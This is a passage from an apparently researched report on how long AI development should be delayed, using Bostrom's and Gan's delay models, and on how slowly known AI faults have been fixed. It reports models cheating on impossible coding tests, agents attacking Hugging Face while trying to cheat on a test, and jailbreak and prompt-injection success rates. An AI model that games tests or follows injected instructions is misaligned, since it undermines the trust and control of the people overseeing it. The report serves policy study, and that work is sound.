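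Sacks also objects to where the threshold would be set. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about fixed thresholds, because a start-up that uses a tenth of that compute today would cross this one in about 18 months if its training runs grew as fast as the leaders' have.

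If legislators raise the compute threshold to spare start-ups, it will cover fewer dangerous models, because better methods allow developers to build them with less compute. *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold may have to fall for this reason. VandeHei and Allen add that small models also carry risks, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Legislators could ease the conflict between sparing start-ups and covering dangerous models by using tests for dangerous capabilities alongside the compute threshold, and by paying for small companies' tests.

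Amodei's proposals from June contain some protection against capture. Independent testers would examine only models above a compute threshold. The government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. His waiting period would probably hurt the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models to use in their own research. A start-up that trains small models would lose little. The charge of capture is therefore weaker against limits on speed than against expensive paperwork, where it is fairly strong.

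An agreement between the leading companies is harder to defend, because it could protect them from competition with one another. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm that a product causes. Liability applies to large and small companies alike and doesn't require a regulator to approve each model. But it pays out only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

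Some people also fear that a temporary delay will become permanent. The AI Daily Brief, discussing the employees' letter in July, warned that power given to the government "does not come back". An expiry date would help, but the delay may then end before the safety work is finished. A delay that lasts until the risk falls below a set level avoids this, but nobody can promise when it will end. Gan shows that a regulator can guarantee both the end date and the risk level only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 had a clear end but no assurance that six months would be enough. A ban that lasts until someone proves stronger systems safe could go on indefinitely, particularly if people cannot agree on what would count as proof.

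## How long a delay is worth it

Several researchers have tried to calculate the best length for a delay, and they all make much the same comparison. While a developer waits, safety research makes the eventual deployment less risky, but people go on dying of things that advanced AI might have prevented, and other dangers remain. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than this harm builds up.

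Most of these calculations concern superintelligence, where the possible benefits and harms are largest. Their inputs are guesses or assumptions, so the exact number of years matters less than which factors lengthen or shorten the delay.

### When waiting stops paying

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed one of the simplest models for timing the launch of a superintelligence. As Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder weighed the background danger that accumulates each year against the one-off danger of the launch. In his model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background danger.

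Let m be the annual death rate without superintelligence, P the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces P. Suppose all that matters is whether a person lives to see a successful launch.

1. If the launch happens now, a living person has a chance of 1 − P of seeing it succeed.
2. Waiting costs m × (1 − P) a year, because some people die before a launch that would have gone well.
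3. Waiting also gains r × P a year, the amount by which research lowers the risk.
4. The gain equals the cost when r × P = m × (1 − P), which gives P = m / (m + r).

A developer should wait until the risk falls to that level, then launch. The table is based on an assumed death rate of 2.5% a year and an assumed 50% risk from launching today.

| Rate at which research lowers the risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
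|---|---:|---:|
| 1% a year | 71% | none |
| 10% a year | 20% | about 9 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | about 5 years |

These rates compound continuously, so a 50% rate lowers the risk by 39% over a year.

If research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths and adds little safety, so the best choice is to launch at once despite the 50% risk. If research is very productive, the risk soon falls far enough to justify launching. The best delay is longest when research is moderately productive.

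This simplified example leaves out the value of life before the launch. The formula ignores the years that people who die in a failed launch would otherwise have had, so it makes launching a very dangerous system look better than it is.

How long to wait also depends on what m stands for. If only the survival of humanity matters, m is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction, about 0.08% by McAleese's guesses. If research lowered the risk from AI by 10% a year, waiting would then be worthwhile until that risk fell to about 0.8%, which would take about 41 years instead of nine.

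Binder's condition therefore implies that some governments will want to launch much earlier than is good for everyone else. If a government sees a 1% chance each year that war will destroy it, and believes superintelligence would protect it, it would launch once the risk of launching fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 5% could prompt it to launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

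### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a much more detailed version. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that after a successful launch, new medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

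If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − P) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk P below about 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. Unlike the simple formula above, his model counts the years people live before the launch. These are some of his results:

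| Risk if launched today | Fall in risk each year | Best delay if all years of life count equally | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

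In this table, a 50% fall means that the risk halves every year, which is faster than the 50% rate in the earlier example.

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further in the future it is. At 3% a year, the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence count as about 18, and the 1,400 years they can expect after a successful launch count as only about 33. Success then less than doubles the value of a person's future, instead of multiplying it by 35. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting therefore makes the best delay much longer when safety research is slow, but it makes little difference when research is fast, because the launch then comes within a few years anyway.

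The results change again if life after the launch would be both longer and twice as good, still with 3% discounting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from 29 years back to none. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 6.7 years.

People may also care less about an extra year of life when they already expect to have many. When Bostrom adds this to the model, the two delays become 4.4 and 8.4 years. Even in this more cautious version, launching after 8.4 years carries about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

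People alive today would want different launch dates, because the old and seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

### Moving fast, then pausing

In the model so far, safety research makes steady progress. But researchers can study only weaker predecessors until a system ready for deployment exists. Once it does, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

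In Bostrom's main examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready. It then falls by 25% over the next year, by 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% drops to about 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years, and 20% after 6.3 years. He calculates that the last six-point drop isn't worth five more years of deaths and postponed benefits, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

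Now suppose the system is still five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it is ready. If developers keep to that schedule and then pause for 1.3 years, they launch at a risk of about 20%. If they could build the system immediately and pause for the same time, they would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26%. The faster plan is better in Bostrom's model. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards a system that is ready to deploy, then pausing briefly before deploying it in full.

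This advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose to illustrate the idea. Amodei's experience with current models supports the assumption that researchers learn more from stronger systems. However, the basic version also assumes that a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that, because it came mostly from an unreleased model.

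Bostrom recognises that the world may become more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that this would shorten the best pause. Medical progress would lengthen it, because fewer people would die during the wait. If other research cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the 50% example would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. Developers then do better to let the test results determine when they launch than to fix a date in advance, because they can launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes any one test 80% of the time, so developers need several passes before they learn much. Testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to postpone the launch when the results are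 bad.

Bostrom also warns that if developers pause too soon and learn little, people may decide that pausing is pointless and refuse to do it later, when it would help more.

### Whether future generations count

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves analysis from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work.

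In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal standpoint, which counts possible future people as well as those alive now. He showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction, because extinction would remove a good future that a delay would only postpone. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Raising its chance by one percentage point is then worth about as much as ten million years of it, so a delay of a few decades loses very little by comparison.

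In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper ignores most of what people want. Many people care about future generations and would refuse a large risk of extinction for a much longer life. He also points out that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers launch superintelligence. He suspects Bostrom will promote a reckless policy while being able to disown it as the result of one limited standpoint.

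Readers made similar objections under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit wrote that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Another reader argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A third argued that death is not the worst possible outcome, because a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

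In his replies, Bostrom said he sees the person-affecting standpoint as one part of a fuller moral view and wouldn't defend it as the correct one. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. One reader who agreed with him cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

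That is a reasonable defence of studying the question, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. But it is a weak argument for launching early, because even a little concern for future generations lengthens the best delay. One reader of the paper recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120 under the 8-month delay. By Bostrom's formula, the longer delay would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

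The economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that as people become richer, they gain less from extra spending but value extra years of life as much as ever, so it can make sense for a rich society to give up some growth for safety. In 2024 he asked how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, people should accept a much higher total risk. The case for taking large risks therefore rests much more on AI saving lives than on AI making people richer.

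Gan notes that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) examine how to regulate a powerful new technology while society is still learning about its harms. Another reason to wait is that people may learn whether the technology is too dangerous to use, even if the delay does not make it safer.

### Why slowing down can add risk

In Bostrom's basic model, all the danger from AI comes at launch. Gan instead spreads it over the whole period of development and divides it into two kinds. State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability. It accumulates every month the model runs, because the model has more chances to cause a catastrophe. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

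Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. If the models at some stage of development carry a state hazard of 2% a month, a developer that gets through the stage in six months accumulates a hazard of 12%, and one that takes a year accumulates 24%. The step hazard is the same for both, so the slower developer has only increased the danger unless it uses the extra time to make its models safer.

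Gan estimates how large this effect could be if safety research achieved nothing. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a developer's compute and delays the strongest model by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule that developers may use only older models for their research, here with a lag of 21 months, would raise it by 16.8 points.

An early pause can lower the risk even without safety research. The models in use are still weak, so waiting adds little danger. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this way. But this result assumes that moving quickly from one level to the next is no more dangerous than moving slowly. People who worry about a compute overhang believe it is more dangerous.

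### A 12-month pause, step by step

Gan's scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI beats top human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. If AI development proceeds at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI during those months is 75%.

That figure is higher than many others. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

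Gan combines the danger from different months by adding their hazards. The total, called the cumulative hazard (H), can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, continues its usual safety research, and then develops its models at the original pace:

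1. The current model stays in operation during the pause. It is fairly weak, so the whole year adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard.
2. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, 35.6% of it remains.
3. The later hazard therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. Adding the 0.018 from the pause gives about 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

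Gan derived the 8.3% monthly gain from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The Project had judged that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated the monthly gain needed to reach 40%. Because the 8.3% rests on that judgement, it isn't evidence that a year's pause would lower the risk that much.

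The table uses the same equations to show how much the results depend on the productivity of safety research. It varies only that number and keeps the risk at full speed at 75%.

| Later hazard removed by each month of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---:|---:|
| none | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

Gan also finds that the best time to pause in the basic scenario is at the start, because the current model is not yet very dangerous and what researchers learn protects every later model. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18 makes matters worse, because a very dangerous model is already running and little later danger remains for the research to prevent.

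This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to pause late. They disagree because Bostrom expects the finished system to make safety research much more productive, while Gan's basic scenario keeps that productivity constant. Gan also tests a version in which productivity triples as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. If the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause, the best time to start the pause is about month 9. That leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. In this scenario, pausing too early raises the risk much less than pausing too late.

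### What a regulator could promise

A regulator might want to limit both the monthly danger and the length of the delay. In Gan's scenario, the delay may last at most 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The combined hazard from the three leading companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, which is roughly a 5% monthly chance of catastrophe.

Without any safety research, just operating the strongest model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Research would have to halve that hazard almost six times to meet the limit. If a developer used all its compute for safety, safety research would get 20 times its usual share, but the developer would learn only about 2.7 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

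Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay adds 12, so the developer has 30 months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could not learn enough in that time, and no rule could keep both promises. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because the 17.2 months leave no compute for building the models.

Gan describes a plan called learn-then-replay that comes close to this minimum. The developer spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then repeats its original development path on an eighth of its enlarged compute and uses the rest for safety. With this plan, the developer can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers bear the 13% loss mentioned earlier. If the assumed productivity is right, the risk is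 2%. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan neither finds a plan that works nor rules one out.

The plan also relies on early safety discoveries still working for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew more capable, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

A monthly limit on the hazard can still allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77%. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays well below the limit until near the end. A regulator that wants to control the total risk should therefore limit it directly.

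### The productivity of safety research

All of these models depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To measure it directly, researchers would need to know the chance of a catastrophe before and after their work, and they cannot observe that chance. The available evidence is narrower. OpenAI's retests after the Hugging Face attack covered one known fault in one setting, and Project Glasswing counted repaired software flaws. Researchers' estimates of how many years alignment needs also vary widely.

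Not knowing the productivity isn't automatically a reason to wait, because a delay is mostly wasted if the research does not work. But a short delay gives developers a chance to find out. The simple formula at the start of this section shows what a year of waiting could gain or lose for people alive today:

| Risk if launched today | Change in a person's chance of seeing a successful launch if research lowers the risk at 1% a year | Change if research lowers it at 50% a year |
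|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | down 0.7 points | up 18 points |
| 5% | down 2.3 points | down 0.4 points |

At a 50% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that the higher rate is correct, so it is a good bet even for someone who strongly doubts that safety research works. At a 5% risk, a full year's wait leaves people alive today worse off at either rate.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would still have good reason to wait at 5%. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.08%, a year's delay lowers the chance of a successful launch by about 0.03 percentage points at the slow rate and raises it by about 1.9 points at the fast rate.

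## How long known AI problems have taken to fix

Researchers have worked on some of AI's faults for a decade or more, and their results give a rough idea of what another year of safety research might achieve. The faults in this section all persist to some degree in 2026. They are a biased sample, because people stop writing about a problem once it is gone. For example, image generators often drew hands with too many fingers in 2022 and now rarely do.

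### Inputs built to fool a model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that an image classifier can mislabel a picture after a change so slight that a person would hardly notice it. They took pictures that the network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The method worked on every picture they tried and every network they studied. Networks trained on different data also mislabelled many of the altered pictures.

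The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures with correct labels to the training data. Other defences clean up each picture first or try to detect the altered ones. Many seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that more than 50 defences published at leading conferences failed this way.

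*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. One standard test uses small pictures in ten categories and lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by about 3%. After more than a decade of work on defences, the most robust model still mislabels 25% of the pictures under attack. When nobody attacks, it labels 94% correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The defended model therefore makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures, though part of that gap comes from other differences between the two models.

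Chatbots brought new versions of the problem, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of altered pictures. The attacker can write anything, instead of making tiny changes to pixels. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, while a wrong label on a picture is easy to recognise.

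Even so, some developers have recently made quick progress against prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a test in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. The rate was 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely lower than the 20.8% against the earlier GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that none of 129 attack scenarios worked in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

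A low failure rate can still be dangerous at scale. A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. If that rate held in ordinary use, an attack hidden on a page that a million agents read would succeed about 2,000 times. Progress can also reverse from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed similar setbacks.

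Jailbreaking has also become harder. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its testers needed several hours to find a general jailbreak, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold between four developers.

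### Models that game their goals

Ten years before he called for a slowdown, Dario Amodei worked at Google and helped write one of the first research agendas for AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It described reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for cleaning up, it may make messes to clean, and if it is judged by how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain.

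Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. A system that pursues the reward hard enough may earn it without producing what the designers want. Complicated systems also have more loopholes, and Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as AI advanced.

Amodei and colleagues suggested capping rewards, combining several kinds of reward, and training a second system to look for loopholes in the first. They also suggested deliberately planting a loophole and stopping any system that used it. They thought these ideas would help, but wrote that fully solving the problem "seems very difficult".

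Skalse, Howe and colleagues later gave a mathematical reason for this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a measure unhackable if a system that scores better on it can never do worse at the real goal. They proved that when a system can behave in any way, a measure that differs from the real goal can be unhackable only in a trivial case, such as when it gives every behaviour the same score. Developers therefore can't count on finding a safe substitute for the real goal, so they have to make cheating rarer and catch the cheating that remains.

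Researchers have at least found better ways to measure this kind of cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking a rule. Anthropic runs a similar test. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When testers told the models not to cheat, the rate fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6, so even one of the most capable models still had the problem ten years after it was on the research agenda.

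The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a test. In November, *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) described a promising change to training that discourages cheating. A month later, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Part of such a drop could come from models recognising the tests.

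### False answers stated confidently

In 2018, researchers at Google described "hallucinations" in translation software. After a small change to a sentence, the software could produce fluent text unrelated to the original. Chatbots, which can invent a court case or a medical study as fluently as they describe a real one, made the problem familiar to the public.

Developers have tried letting models look facts up and training them to say when they don't know an answer. The usual tests discouraged the second approach. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. A model that guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says it doesn't know.

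The company's own test takes points off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

Artificial Analysis published these rates for leading models in October and November 2026:

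| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that a model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% would give false answers to about 24 of the other 40, and the one with a rate of 4% to about two. A model could reach 0% by refusing every question, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of correct answers.

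The best rates have fallen quickly since the test appeared. In late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis went from 17% in spring 2026 to 4% by October. A model that often declines to answer may look less capable to customers. The large gap between leading developers suggests that they differ more in how willing they are to accept that risk than in what they know how to do, and extra time would do little to make them more willing.

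### Understanding what happens inside models

Szegedy and colleagues also found that networks are hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had looked for the pictures that most strongly activate a single unit of a network, to learn what each unit represents. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, one unit might respond to a loop at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues got equally meaningful sets of pictures from random combinations of units. A concept therefore doesn't usually have a unit of its own, and researchers can't interpret a network one unit at a time.

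Researchers took about ten years to find a partial workaround for this problem in large language models. They train another network to separate a model's internal activity into "features", each of which corresponds more closely to one idea. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from a commercial model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

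In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how features combine to produce an answer. They wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share is their own judgement, since researchers have no agreed test for understanding a model. In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported that features were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave research on features lower priority.

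Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to be able to detect most problems in a model by looking inside it. Researchers can already use features and similar tools to investigate a particular behaviour. But nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and show that it has no dangerous goals.

### OpenAI's plan to align superintelligence in four years

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve a much harder problem, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company announced a new team for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had already secured.

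The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to do the rest of the work. That required three things:

1. A way to train the automated researcher on tasks that people can't easily judge.
2. A way to check that the training had worked, including by looking inside the model.
3. A way to test the checks, by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team could catch them.

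In December 2023 the team published an experiment on how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The result was encouraging, but GPT-4 lost a good deal of its ability, and the experiment gave it no incentive to deceive its supervisor.

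Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team ten months after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% of the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams and continued its safety research in those teams.

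The original deadline is July 2027, and no company has announced a solution. OpenAI gave the plan less than one year and, by Fortune's account, only part of the planned resources, so it was not a fair test of whether four years is enough. It is better evidence that a company may stop funding long-term safety work well before the work is due to finish.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the most measurable safety record of any AI product. They travel a known number of miles, and American companies must report the cars' crashes to the federal government, so anyone can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Three companies also took noticeably different amounts of care.

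**Waymo** began as a Google project in 2009. Its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over, before it opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In February 2023, 14 years after the project began, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no one in the driving seat. Over those miles, its cars had two collisions of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

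Uber started later than Waymo and was trying to catch up. In March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The New York Times reported days later that Uber wanted to launch a driverless service by the end of that year, although its cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without a driver stepping in. Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions in California.

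The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

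The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone, and the board named this as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had no formal safety plan, and a few months earlier it had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

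Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through improved software, which began braking more than four seconds before impact. So engineers could correct this fault fairly quickly once they looked for it, and longer testing on closed tracks might well have exposed it.

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, which General Motors controlled, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding to new cities at the time. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

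California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. One reason it gave was that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Neither company profited from moving quickly.

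Waymo's success is not proof that patience alone makes a product safe, since it also had a rich parent company, different sensors and a head start. But its current record is impressive. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with these results:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
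| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over those miles, compared with roughly 180 for Waymo. These are Waymo's own figures, and the company raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large benefit. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

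Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, for whom they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Any death would increase the distance needed. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, but a company can gather this evidence much faster once its cars are in wide use.

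The human figures in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways, where the company has had more trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

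Waymo then stopped all freeway rides. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to operate on city streets.

Waymo had known for months that its cars could drive into construction zones. After similar incidents in May, California imposed a restriction and Waymo took corrective steps, but the cars did it again. Closures differ in their cones, signs and workers, so a repair that works at one site may fail at the next. Waymo had an excellent average record and 17 years of development behind it, and it still needed more than six months to fix how its cars handled one unusual situation.

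### Why some problems gave way and others did not

Three conditions seem to explain much of the difference in how quickly these problems get fixed. Researchers make faster progress when they have a clear measure of success, when they can reproduce a failure to study it, and when the problem doesn't change while they work on it.

| Problem | Clear measure? | Repeatable failures? | Stable target? |
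|---|---|---|---|
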